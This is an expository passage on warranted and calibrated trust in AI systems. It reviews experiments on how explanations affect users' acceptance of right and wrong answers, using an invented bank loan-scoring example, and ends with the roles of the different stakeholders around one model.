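If warranted trust depends on the model's quality, researchers can test for it by changing that quality. Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring people's trust, making the model worse or better, or replacing it with an oracle that is always right, and then measuring trust again. A larger change in trust means that more of it was warranted.

Here is the test with invented numbers. A bank asks two groups of officers how many of the model's next 100 scores they expect to be right, and pays them a bonus for good lending decisions so that they have something to lose. The model is right 85 times in 100, and both groups say 85 on average. The bank then adds random noise to the scores until the model is right only 65 times in 100. Both groups work through another 200 old loan files and learn how each loan turned out. When the bank asks again, one group says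 67 and the other says 84, so trust fell by 18 points in the first group and by 1 in the second, while the model's accuracy fell by 20. A survey of how much the officers trusted the model before the change could not have distinguished the two groups.

The extra files are necessary because people's trust can respond to a change only if some evidence of it reaches them. An officer who relies on published test figures will not react until someone publishes new ones, though her trust may well be warranted in the longer run. The bank must also change nothing else. If it swapped in a cheaper model with an uglier screen, the second group's trust might fall because of the screen.

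Miller, who co-wrote the original account, applies the same idea to explanations. In one design he describes, participants get to know two models, one of which the researchers have made worse, for instance by adding noise. They then choose which model will handle a series of new tasks, without seeing either model's answers. If an explanation method works, participants who had the explanations should pick the better model more often than those who did not. Miller wants researchers to record choices like these as well as ratings, because people's stated trust does not always match what they do. He adds that small bonuses are a weak substitute for serious risks, so a good result in the laboratory does not justify trust when the stakes are high.

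### Warranted trust and calibrated trust

Automation researchers studied how much people trusted machines long before anyone asked in this way what caused that trust. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, report that Lee and Moray used "trust calibration" in 1994 for the correspondence between a person's trust in automation and what the automation can do. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for trust calibration, subtracts an estimate of the system's trustworthiness from an estimate of the user's trust. A result close to zero means trust is well calibrated, a large positive result means over-trust, and a large negative result means under-trust. Designers can set a stricter threshold where the risks are higher.

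The level of trust matters because it affects how people use a system. Trust that exceeds the system's trustworthiness leads to misuse, as when the officer lends on a score she should have questioned, while too little trust leads to disuse, as when she ignores good scores and turns away people who would have repaid. Both can be dangerous. Mehrotra and colleagues give a train accident in Baltimore as an example of disuse, because operators' reluctance to trust their control systems contributed to it.

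None of this explains why a person trusts the model. Miller describes a measure by Schmidt and Biessmann that divides the information a person's answers share with the model's answers by the information the person's answers share with the correct answers. A result of 1 counts as perfectly calibrated trust. Miller objects that the measure captures agreement rather than reliance. A person who never looked at the model would also score 1 if both the person and the model got every case right.

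Writers often treat "warranted" and "calibrated" as the same thing. Jacovi and colleagues remark that people sometimes use "calibrated" to mean "warranted", and Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, use the two words together. Miller labels all trust in a trustworthy model "warranted" in a table, although his text says that the trustworthiness must cause the trust. Trust can have either property without the other. Four officers with invented numbers illustrate this. Each says how many of 100 scores she expects to be right.

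| | Trust matches the model's quality (calibrated) | Trust does not match (uncalibrated) |
|---|---|---|
| **The model's quality causes the trust (warranted)** | Anna compares scores with repayments. She expects 85 when the model gets 85 right, and 65 when it gets 65 right. | Beth compares them too, but makes excuses for some of the errors. She expects 95 when the model gets 85 right, and 75 when it gets 65 right. |
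| **Something else causes the trust (unwarranted)** | Carol likes the interface and always expects 85. At the moment the model happens to get 85 right. | Dora likes the interface and always expects 95. The model gets 65 right. |

Carol's trust matches the model's accuracy by luck. This causes no problems while the accuracy holds, but if it falls to 65%, she will over-trust the model by 20 points and have no way to notice. Beth always over-trusts the model, so she makes bad loans even in months when it does well, but she does react when it gets worse. A bank could help Beth by showing her how many errors she has been excusing, but Carol needs a different basis for her trust.

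A bank that measured only calibration, and only once, could not tell Anna from Carol. If it ran the manipulation test and looked only at the size of the change, it could not tell Anna from Beth, because both lower their estimates by 20. To tell all four apart, the bank has to record both the level of trust and the change.

### When an explanation should lower trust

Jacovi and colleagues consider the usual claim that interpretability increases trust incomplete. In their account, interpretability should make a model more trustworthy, increase trust in a trustworthy model, or increase distrust of an untrustworthy one. It might make a model more trustworthy, for example, by showing which cases the model gets right, even if it is right only half the time. In each case, a contract must be stated, and the resulting trust or distrust must be warranted.

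Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, reach a similar view by considering model design. They first say everyone agrees that interpretability is a key element of trust, but later warn that interpretable models may equally enable distrust, because such models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself". *Contextual Trust* (2023) likewise argues that a good explanation can give an obvious reason for distrust. If the bank's officer reads the weights and sees that late payments *raise* an applicant's score, she has probably found a coding error and should stop trusting the model at once. The model's transparency has helped her by exposing the problem.

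Rudin and colleagues also have in mind a real system, COMPAS. This proprietary tool predicts whether people will reoffend, and it influences bail, parole and sentencing decisions across the United States. Its calculation could involve more than 130 variables, and typing errors in them have affected the results. A judge who could see how each entry changed the score would be more likely to spot a mistyped one and set the score aside, though she would still have to know enough to recognise the entry as odd.

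"Earning trust" is therefore a poor measure of success if it only means that trust went up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that officers without explanations follow 70 of every 100 scores, whether the model is good or bad. One explanation method raises this to 80 for both models. Another raises it to 75 for the good model and lowers it to 40 for the bad one, an average of 57.5. Judged only by the increase in reliance, the first method looks better, even though it makes officers follow the bad model more often and doesn't help them recognise it. Miller concludes that a rise in trust is meaningless unless the researchers know how trustworthy the model was.

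A researcher who means deserved trust has to show that the model deserved it, which a trust questionnaire alone cannot do. This applies even if, as a defender of the original claim could argue, "earn" already implies deserving and nobody ever meant trust in a bad model. Jacovi and colleagues read the literature in this generous way.

### Can every expectation be a contract?

Jacovi and colleagues hold that all trust between people and AI is contractual and that any discussion of it must make the contract explicit. They suggest the European Commission's requirements for trustworthy AI, such as privacy and non-discrimination, as a guide to useful contracts. An explicit contract helps to expose misunderstandings. For example, an officer may assume that the score takes account of an applicant's recent job loss, and a written contract would show her that the developer never promised this.

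Some expectations are hard to write down, however. Jacovi and colleagues note that fairness has several formal measures, each covering only one aspect of it, and that no model can satisfy them all. Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan and 60 of 100 in another. A perfect model approves 80 and 60, which gives both groups an error rate of zero but different approval rates. If the bank insists on approving 70 in each group, it must refuse at least 10 people in the first group who would have repaid and accept at least 10 in the second who will default. When repayment rates differ, a model can equalise both approval rates and error rates only if its approvals are unrelated to who will repay. "Treat applicants equally" can therefore mean at least two different contracts, and somebody has to choose between them. Mehrotra and colleagues found in their 2025 review that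 people with the power to define trustworthiness shape what it means, and here the bank has that power, not the applicant.

Benk and Sokol argue that calibration needs known correct answers and a fixed set of goals and options, and that many decisions have neither. In their example, a hiker in fog, with a storm approaching, asks an AI tool which of two paths to take. The tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one, but that path has no trees to shelter under, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures her head. The tool fulfilled a contract to find the shorter path, yet she may have needed to ask whether to walk on at all. A contract to find the path without injuries would be closer to what she wanted, but nobody could check it, because nobody can know how the other path would have turned out.

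They accept that calibration works for well-defined problems, and predicting default is nearly one, since borrowers either repay or don't. Whether the bank *should* lend to a family that could repay only by going without heating is a separate question that repayment records can't settle. The parents in Baier's example had presumably never told their babysitter to leave the nursery walls alone, but they trusted her anyway. The demand for an explicit contract therefore seems right as a rule for people who make claims about trust in a model, but less convincing as a description of everything trust can involve.

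### Is the definition too permissive?

Under the formal definition, trust is warranted if it is "theoretically possible" to change the model's capability in a way that changes the person's trust. Almost all trust would meet this condition. Even Carol, who likes the interface, would stop trusting the model if it began to refuse every applicant. Read literally, the definition makes her trust warranted, which contradicts the example Jacovi and colleagues use to explain it.

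The wording also does not require trust to move in the same direction as the model's quality. Suppose the model's deterioration made its scores more extreme, and an officer mistook this for confidence and trusted the model more. Her trust would have changed because the model's capability changed, so it would count as warranted. Jacovi and colleagues plainly did not intend this, and requiring trust to rise and fall with quality would exclude it.

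The manipulation test does better than the definition because it measures how much trust changes. Jacovi and colleagues define trust as either warranted or not, though they admit that this is unrealistic because trust comes in degrees. If warrant does too, most of the problem disappears. Carol's trust is then very slightly warranted, because only a spectacular failure would reduce it.

Someone must still decide which changes people ought to notice. Over 100 loans, the number of correct scores from a model with 85 percent accuracy typically varies by three or four by chance, so it would be hard to blame an officer for missing a fall to 82. The kind of change matters as much as its size. If the model kept its overall accuracy but began to misjudge applicants from one neighbourhood more often, Anna would still expect 85 correct scores, and her trust in the model's accuracy would be as warranted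 as before. But if she also trusted it to treat applicants equally, only a test that made the model treat them less equally could show whether that trust was warranted.

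## What explanations do to users' trust in experiments

In a typical experiment, researchers show people a model's output, add an explanation for some of them, and ask how much they trust the model or whether they accept its answer. If those who saw explanations report more trust, a bank still doesn't know whether explanations would lead its loan officers to trust the right scores. To find out, researchers have to compare what people do when the model is right with what they do when it is wrong.

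### Do explanations raise trust?

Atf and Lewis searched three databases for papers from 2017 to 2024, found 1,305 records and pooled 90 studies that reported suitable statistics on explainability and trust. The pooled correlation between the two was 0.196, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. A correlation of 0 would mean that trust showed no tendency to rise with explainability, and a correlation of 1 would mean that it rose with explainability in a perfect straight line. Squaring the correlation shows that about 4 percent of the variation in trust is associated with explainability.

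Their abstract calls this correlation "moderate", but "weak" is the better word, which their results section uses along with a scale on which anything from 0.1 to 0.3 counts as weak. The correlation is very unlikely to be zero, but how explainable a system is reveals very little about how much its users trust it.

The studies also differ widely around this average. Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78 percent, which means that about 78 percent of the variation in the studies' results reflects real differences between them rather than chance. Their estimate of the size of those differences implies that the true correlation in most comparable studies would lie between 0.01 and 0.38. Explainability would therefore be almost unrelated to trust in some settings, while in others the link would be about twice as strong as the average.

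Some of this spread probably comes from combining very different measurements. Sixty of the studies measured trust with questionnaires and 30 used methods such as interviews and observation, so "trust" could mean a rating of confidence in one study and a researcher's reading of how people behaved in another. Some studies also explained a black box with tools like LIME, while others used models that people could interpret directly. The meaning of a single average across these studies is therefore unclear.

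A correlation also does not show that explanations caused the trust. In a survey, people who like a system for some other reason may rate both its explanations and their trust in it highly. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna where Cech and Wagner worked with local residents on a digital tool that showed people their carbon footprints. Participants valued the detailed account of the data and calculations, but it did not much affect their trust. They trusted the tool mainly because they believed researchers, not a profit-seeking company, had made it. A bank could explain its scores just as thoroughly and not have that advantage.

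### Persuasive and informative explanations

An explanation can raise trust by helping people see that an answer is right, or just by sounding convincing. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) calls the first kind of explanation "informative" and the second "persuasive". Informative explanations help people accept a model's right answers and reject its wrong ones, while persuasive explanations lead people to accept more of its answers, right or wrong. The same explanation can be both.

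The worry about persuasion predates today's language models. Palod and colleagues cite *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which showed that explanations made people agree more with an AI system's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct. They describe a similar result for language models in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), which found that participants answering general knowledge questions relied more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect, when it explained them.

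Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation in one experiment. They had DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, solve mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. They recruited people who had finished high school, so that participants would know enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems themselves. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement on top of a base payment of three dollars.

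Participants were in five groups of 25. One group saw only the model's answer. Another also saw its full reasoning trace, the text the model wrote before answering. A third saw a summary of that trace, which is roughly what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users. The other two groups saw an explanation that a different model wrote afterwards. For one group, that model was told to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't, and for the other, to give reasons for and against the answer. The last column below is the difference between the two rates, which would be zero if people accepted right and wrong answers equally often.

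| What participants saw | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 16.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 20.8 |

People who saw only the answer could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw any kind of explanation, including the one-sided argument, were better at it. The one-sided argument was also persuasive, since people who saw it accepted more wrong answers as well as more right ones, but most of the increase was in right answers.

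Palod and colleagues draw a different conclusion, writing that arguments for and against were "the only condition that genuinely improves" people's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But in their own figures, the reasoning trace did just as well by that standard. They also say that only arguments for and against led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than when they saw the answer alone. The summary also did both, though to a lesser extent.

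Palod and colleagues also measured false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3 percent, among people who saw no explanation, compared with 43.9 percent with the one-sided argument, 41.9 percent with the trace and 40.9 percent with arguments on both sides. Yet they say that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust. They acknowledge the high figure for the answer alone in a footnote, and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects.

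The significance tests in the appendix each compare the two-sided explanation with one of the alternatives. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. For correct judgements overall, the odds ratio for the trace was 1.01 (p = 0.93), so there is no sign that either was better. People who saw only the answer had lower odds of judging correctly than people who saw both sides (0.72, p = 0.032), and those who saw only the argument in favour had higher odds of accepting a wrong answer (1.73, p = 0.017). Neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for the twelve comparisons of accuracy and acceptance. Each group judged no more than 100 wrong answers, so even the seven-point difference between the trace and the two-sided explanation in wrong answers accepted could easily be chance.

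The experiment therefore gives some evidence that arguments on both sides are better than no explanation, and that they lead people to accept fewer of the AI's errors than a one-sided argument does. It gives no evidence that they help people judge whether the AI is right better than a reasoning trace does.

There is still a case for preferring explanations that give both sides. The group that saw them accepted 57.3 percent of all answers, the same share as the group with no explanation, but was better at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. People who saw the trace told right answers from wrong ones about as well, but were more inclined to accept answers in general. If accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, the group that saw both sides did better because it was more cautious. This applies, for example, to a lender that loses far more on a default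 than it earns on a repaid loan.

The ranking also depends on how often the model is wrong. Palod and colleagues made half the answers wrong, because nearly any explanation looks good when the model is almost always right. The bank's model is right 85 times in 100. If people accepted its right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, they would judge about 71 of 100 answers correctly with the reasoning trace, 66 with arguments on both sides and 58 with the answer alone. If they accepted every answer, they would be correct on 85. The rates would surely change as people got used to a better model, but the calculation shows why an explanation that makes people more doubtful is not always an improvement.

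Participants' opinions were a poor guide to how well the explanations reflected the model's reasoning. People said 83 percent of the time that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the model had reached its answer, and 56.5 percent of the time that the reasoning trace did. Yet a different model had written the one-sided argument afterwards, without access to how R1 had solved the problem. The trace was at least R1's own text, though it may not have described the computation faithfully.

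People also seem to have used the quality of a trace as a clue to whether the answer was correct. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted 86.7 percent of the answers, and 55.8 percent of their judgements were correct. When they did not, they accepted only 35.6 percent and were correct 66.7 percent of the time, because most of the answers they doubted were wrong. A loan officer who spends longer on files with odd explanations is hoping for a similar pattern. But if the explanations were better written, the clue could disappear without the model becoming any more accurate.

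### When the explanation itself is wrong

Palod and colleagues varied the kind of explanation and asked people about the answer. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, instead put errors into explanations and tested whether people noticed them. They used moral scenarios, each with a picture, a short description and a label recording whether annotators had found the behaviour acceptable. A model produced step-by-step reasoning and a verdict, which matched the label in half the cases and contradicted it in the other half.

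The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing an important step, inserting a contradiction, or adding a plausible detail that was in neither the picture nor the text. Each of 800 participants saw one example. They said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

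| Reasoning | Reported an error (%) | Reported an error, verdict matched the label (%) | Reported an error, verdict went against the label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5 | 4 | 27 |
| Missing step | 39.4 | 31 | 48 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 | 55 | 82 |
| Invented detail | 66.3 | 51 | 78 |

Missing steps were by far the hardest errors to notice. A reader can point to a contradiction or an invented object, but to notice a gap she has to know what should have been there. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought a missing step was too obvious to state, rather than overlooking it. When the researchers examined reasoning that six models had written without any planted errors, missing steps were the most common fault.

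For the bank, this suggests that an explanation could most easily mislead an officer by leaving something out. If it cited six late payments, she could check the file and find only two. But nothing would look wrong in an explanation that cited the late payments correctly and left out that the applicant's postcode had also lowered the score.

People's trust ratings followed the verdict more closely than the reasoning. Trust and agreement with the verdict had a correlation of 0.82, although trust was lower on average. Contradictory reasoning for a verdict that matched the label got an average trust rating of 3.10, while sound reasoning for a verdict that went against the label got only 1.97. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that users equate trust with agreement and neglect the quality of the reasoning.

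That may be too hard on the participants. They had seen one judgement from a system they knew nothing else about, and had to say whether they would trust it with similar judgements. Whether its verdict seemed right was probably the best evidence they had. A sensible person might also prefer a system that reached an acceptable moral verdict by a muddled argument to a system that argued neatly for an unacceptable verdict.

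Park and colleagues further suggest that people who agree with a verdict examine the reasoning less. The table allows a partial check, because people also reported errors in reasoning that had none. They did so 4 percent of the time when the verdict matched the label and 27 percent when it did not. Subtracting these false alarms leaves 27 points for missing steps, 51 for contradictions and 47 for invented details when the verdict matched, and 21, 55 and 51 when it did not. By this measure, people could tell flawed reasoning from sound reasoning about equally well in both cases, and those who saw an unwelcome verdict were mostly just more willing to report errors. An officer who disagrees with a score may likewise find more of the real errors in its explanation, but she will also report some that are not there.

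The tone of an explanation also affected how often people reported errors in it. Park and colleagues rewrote the reasoning in a hedged tone, with words like "might" and "perhaps", or a confident one, with words like "clearly" and "definitely". People reported errors in 50.4 percent of the hedged explanations, 47.0 percent of the neutral ones and 40.5 percent of the confident ones. Their ratings of agreement and trust barely changed, so a questionnaire about trust would not have revealed the effect.

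These percentages appear to include the reasoning without planted errors, since the three kinds of error alone would average about 58 percent. A confident tone could therefore have made people report fewer imaginary errors as well as fewer real ones. But the effect was greatest for missing steps, so at least part of it came from people overlooking real errors.

### Explanations that people can check

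Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's influential *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) argues that an explanation helps people decide, rather than merely persuading them, when it lets them verify the AI system's answer. Most explanations don't allow this, which Fok and Weld think is why people working with a system that explains its answers so rarely do better than both the person alone and the system alone.

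Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Few people could quickly say which two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to give 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 and 97 do. When an explanation makes a hard problem's answer easy to check, users can reject a wrong answer without trusting the system. An explanation that only reports what influenced the answer may not help them tell whether it is right, even if the report is faithful.

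Several of the results above fit this thesis. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found, according to Palod and colleagues, that people relied less on a language model's incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. Readers can look up a source, and they can detect an inconsistency fairly easily because both conflicting statements are there to compare. An inconsistency gives them a reason to doubt the answer even if they can't look anything up.

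Palod and colleagues' own experiment is a harder case for the thesis because it used problems that participants were not supposed to be able to verify. On a strict reading, explanations should not have helped at all, yet people who saw a trace or arguments on both sides judged more answers correctly than people who saw neither. Verification may come in degrees, since someone who could never have worked out an integral may still notice that a sign has changed between two lines.

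Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time or could not solve the problem. When they said they might solve it, correct judgements rose from 47.4 to 61.0 percent with the one-sided argument. When they said they could not, the rise was only from 46.7 to 51.2 percent. This difference fits the idea that people need some ability to check an argument before it can inform them. But the summary of the reasoning helped more when people said they could not solve the problem. People who said they knew the answer, and so could verify it unaided, did best without any explanation, at 80 percent, although there were presumably few of them.

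Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, tested explanations that should be close to ideal, because each was true and revealed how good the answer was. They used an automated system to generate two answers to each of 30 questions, one based on relevant documents and the other of lower quality. Crowd workers said which answer they trusted more, then judged the same pair again with explanations attached. The explanation for a good answer might list the passages that supported it. For a poor answer, it might state that the answer had no traceable origin or name aspects of the topic it had left out.

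People trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations, and in 165 with them. In 69 cases they switched from the worse answer to the better one. The explanations informed people, though the study had only 21 workers, and asking about the same pair twice may have hinted at what the researchers hoped to see. In the other 135 comparisons, people did not prefer the better answer even after reading a truthful note about its quality. Their comments show that they often liked the worse answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice, and that some thought sources were irrelevant to matters of opinion.

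It is less clear that people were verifying anything. One worker wrote that an answer's quoted sources "look authoritative", which is a judgement about appearance. If invented sources would have looked just as authoritative, the explanations worked because they were honest, not because people could check them. The experiment included no dishonest explanations, so we can't tell whether this was the case. In a study by Sharma and colleagues, cited by Palod and colleagues, people who saw responses one at a time rated those with unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones.

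The thesis suggests expecting only modest benefits from explanations of credit scores. An explanation can help the officer check the facts behind a score, such as whether a late payment belongs to this applicant or to someone with the same name. She still can't verify the prediction, because nobody can confirm today that a person will default next year.

### Do people decide better?

A bank may care more about the quality of its loan officers' decisions than about their trust. Haag (2026) pooled 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI) in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. The articles covered tasks in which people sorted cases into categories, as loan officers do when they approve or refuse a loan. An earlier analysis by Schemmer and colleagues covered nine articles and found a positive effect overall.

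In studies with 4,589 participants, people who had an AI system's output and an explanation did better on average than people who worked alone. But in studies with 7,706 participants, people who had both did only slightly better on average than people who had the output without an explanation. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the output. A company that tested a model with explanations only against unaided staff would probably credit the explanations with gains that came mostly from the output.

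Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design or reporting had distorted the result, and found that studies with a higher risk tended to report larger gains. Haag also compared explanations that show which inputs mattered, what would have changed the outcome, or which cases were similar. The kind of explanation made no significant difference by itself. The applicant, for example, might learn that her debt ratio counted most against her, that she would have passed with two fewer late payments, or that three earlier borrowers with similar files had defaulted.

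A small average effect could hide opposing effects. If an explanation persuades people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones, the gains and losses partly cancel out. Haag also cites experiments by Bauer and colleagues in which explanations changed how much weight people gave to different information, and their performance fell. Explanations might still be worth having on some tasks, but a bank would need to test whether its own task was one of them.

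Making people more suspicious does not solve the problem either. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested several ways to reduce overreliance on a language model's advice. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, people relied less on bad advice, but their reliance did not become more appropriate overall. A general warning can have this effect by persuading people to reject good advice along with bad, without helping them tell the two apart.

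Confidence scores have a similar limit. Palod and colleagues cite Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, who found that showing these scores calibrated people's trust but did not improve their decisions. Someone who learns that the model is right about 70 percent of the time on similar cases can adjust her trust to match and still not know whether the model is wrong in this case.

### What the experiments measure

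Nearly all of these experiments describe their results in terms of trust, but they measure different things. In a self-report, people say how they feel or what they believe about a system, often by rating their agreement with a statement such as "I trust the AI system's outputs" from 1 to 7. This is the most direct way to ask about an attitude, but the answers are easy to misread. A high rating could mean that the person expects accurate answers, finds the system pleasant or merely liked its last output. In Park and colleagues' experiment, ratings of trust and of agreement with the verdict shared about two-thirds of their variation, so asking about trust added little to asking about agreement.

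Agreement and acceptance are closer to behaviour. A researcher can count how often people accept right and wrong answers, as Palod and colleagues did, to see whether an explanation helps people tell them apart. But a participant can accept an answer without trusting the model that gave it, because she might recognise a correct answer from school or guess. What Palod and colleagues call false trust is strictly a mistaken belief about one answer. This distinction matters less if the aim is to prevent bad decisions, since an officer who approves the wrong loan does the same damage whether or not she trusts the model.

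Error detection measures whether people scrutinise an explanation. It can reveal effects that self-reports miss, as the results on tone did. However, asking people whether there is an error prompts them to look for one, and they may look less hard when nobody asks. Their error reports also mix scrutiny with disagreement, as the false alarms showed. Finding an error also doesn't always mean that a person should stop relying on the model. An officer might notice a clumsy sentence in the explanation and still follow the score, because the bank's records show that the model is usually right.

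A deeper problem is that participants seldom have much to lose, so they rarely need to trust in the sense of accepting vulnerability. Palod and colleagues did better than most by paying participants for correct judgements, but a mistake still cost only 25 cents. Park and colleagues' participants risked no money, and the researchers list the lack of consequential decisions as a limitation. Both experiments may have recorded people's opinions about an answer more than their willingness to depend on it.

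Higher stakes could change the results in either direction. An officer responsible for a large loan might read an explanation more carefully than a crowd worker would, and so catch more of its errors. But she might also follow the score without checking it, because a convincing explanation would give her something to show her manager if the loan went bad. Experiments with small payments cannot rule out either possibility.

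This weakness affects ratings of trust more than people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. That ability depends largely on what an explanation shows, and a missing step would be hard to notice however strong the incentive. People gave the trust ratings without having to act on them. The experiments are also short. Palod and colleagues' participants spent about 20 minutes on eight problems, and Park and colleagues' participants judged a single scenario. The loan officer works with the same model for years and finds out which borrowers defaulted, so she has a chance to learn which explanations deserve her attention.

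## Whose trust is in question

Participants in most of these experiments had roughly the loan officer's role, and hardly any were the person the model's output described. But the applicant bears the consequences of the score, and other people depend on the model too, so the claim that interpretability earns the user's trust is incomplete without a statement of which user is meant.

### The people around one model

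Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, describe six roles people can have around a machine learning system. Besides decision subjects, such as the applicant, there are creators, who own or build the system, and data subjects, whose personal data trained it. Operators enter data and receive the output, executors make decisions based on that output, and examiners audit or investigate the system. One person can have several roles.

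The loan officer is both operator and executor, because she reads the score and then decides. In their own loan example, Tomsett and colleagues split the two roles. The lender's front-line staff run the system but only pass on the result, because senior employees have already decided what to do for each score. An officer in that position has little reason to ask whether the score deserves her trust, but her managers do have reason to ask, even though they may never meet an applicant.

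The table applies the roles to the bank and adds the public, for whom Tomsett and colleagues have no role.

| Person | What they risk | Contract they care about | What they can inspect | Explanation that would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (creator) | A faulty product and lost customers | The model meets its specification | Code, training data, parameters and any test they care to run | A detailed account of how the model works, to find and repair errors |
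| Bank (owner or executor) | Defaults, lost business, lawsuits | Approved loans make money and comply with the law | Repayment records, and as much of the model as the developer allows | A summary of how scores behave across all applicants |
| Loan officer (operator and executor) | Blame for a bad loan | The score is right, or she can tell when it is wrong | One score and one file at a time | The inputs that mattered in this case, in a form she can check |
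| Applicant (decision subject) | Refusal, or a higher interest rate than she deserves | The bank uses correct data and treats her as it treats others | Usually the decision and whatever reasons the bank gives | What counted against her, and what she could dispute or change |
| Past borrower (data subject) | Loss of privacy | The bank uses her records only as agreed | Often nothing | How her data affects the model, and what deleting it would change |
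| Auditor or regulator (examiner) | Reputation or office, but no loan | The bank keeps to the rules | Whatever the law or the bank lets them see | Stored decisions with their original explanations, and a way to try new cases |
| Public | Unfair or reckless lending | Somebody competent checks lenders and can stop them | Published findings | What the rules are and who enforces them |

Some of these needs hardly overlap. A past borrower never sees the scores that her records helped to produce, so an explanation of one score doesn't help her. She might want to know what will happen if she asks the bank to delete her data. Tomsett and colleagues point out that the answer depends on the type of model. If the bank scores applicants by comparing them with the most similar stored cases, deleting her record can change scores at once. If it uses a neural network, her data will keep influencing scores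 until somebody retrains the model.

An examiner investigating a refusal from two years ago needs the explanation the bank gave at the time. If the software has to generate it again, the result should be identical. The examiner may also want to enter altered files to see how sensitive the decision was. A bank that retrains its model every month can make both possible only if it keeps the old versions.

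People on the building side differ among themselves too. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), a study of practitioners in industry, divides the people who work on interpretability into model "builders", "breakers" and "consumers", whose tasks vary from the first design to deployment. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) argue that the worst misunderstandings arise when engineers hand a model over. An engineer may deliver a ranked list of influential inputs and believe she has explained the model, but the people who must use it want to know why the debt ratio outranks late payments, what would happen if an applicant paid off a card, and whether the data are reliable in all conditions. Paterakis and colleagues draw partly on their own projects, and some of them work for a software vendor,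 but the mismatch they describe is easy to see in the table.

People's access to a model differs as much as their needs do, and Shen ranks it by level. A person at level 0 does not know that the model exists. At level 1 she knows about it but can run it only in limited ways, at level 2 she can run it as often as she likes, and at level 3 she can also see how it works. The developer of the credit model is at level 2 or 3, depending on whether the model is transparent. The officer is nearer to level 1, since she can score the files that reach her desk but probably can't test the model on 10,000 invented applicants. The applicant is at level 1 at best, and many past borrowers are at level 0.

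### Conflicts between them

A loan officer can be right to trust a model that an applicant is right to distrust. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 of every 1,000 applicants have long credit histories and 100 have short ones, perhaps because they recently moved to the country. The model is right about 792 of the applicants with long histories and 58 of those with short ones. It is therefore right about 850 of the 1,000, and an officer who expects it to be right 85% of the time trusts it the right amount. But it is right about only 58% of applicants with short histories, so an applicant in that group would be wrong to trust it to judge her accurately.

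Both attitudes can be warranted, because the officer and the applicant hold the model to different contracts. The officer could truthfully tell the applicant that the model is usually right without giving her any reason to change her mind.

The bank and the applicant can disagree about whether to trust the model even if it makes no statistical mistakes. Suppose the bank earns $1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses $10,000 on a default. It then breaks even on applicants whose chance of repaying is about 91 percent. An applicant with an 88 percent chance would cost the bank $320 on average, so it refuses her. The score has done what the bank trusted it to do. But if the applicant was hoping for a system that lends to people who will probably repay, she has good reason not to trust this one, and explaining the score to her won't change that.

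Explanations can cause conflict. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may fear that applicants will game a model they understand well, for instance by raising their credit limits. This is a good reason to withhold some details, but not all of them. Paying off a debt, for example, improves both an applicant's score and her ability to repay, so the bank loses nothing by telling her about it. A bank that justifies a refusal by describing three earlier borrowers who defaulted may also reveal those borrowers' personal data. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that owners could give each role different access to explanations, but this leaves the decision to the owners, whose interests are among those in conflict.

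Lipton warns that winning doctors' trust with transparent models might conflict with the longer-term goal of improving care. Again with invented numbers, suppose that doctors alone are right in 75 of 100 cases. A hospital can buy a transparent model that is right in 80 or a black box that is right in 90. The doctors would follow the transparent model in 90 of the 100 cases and the black box in fewer. If they are no more likely to follow a model when it is right than when it is wrong, the transparent model leads to 79.5 correct decisions. The black box does as well if the doctors follow it in only 30 cases, and better if they follow it in more. A hospital that chose by asking doctors which model they trusted could easily choose the one that was worse for patients.

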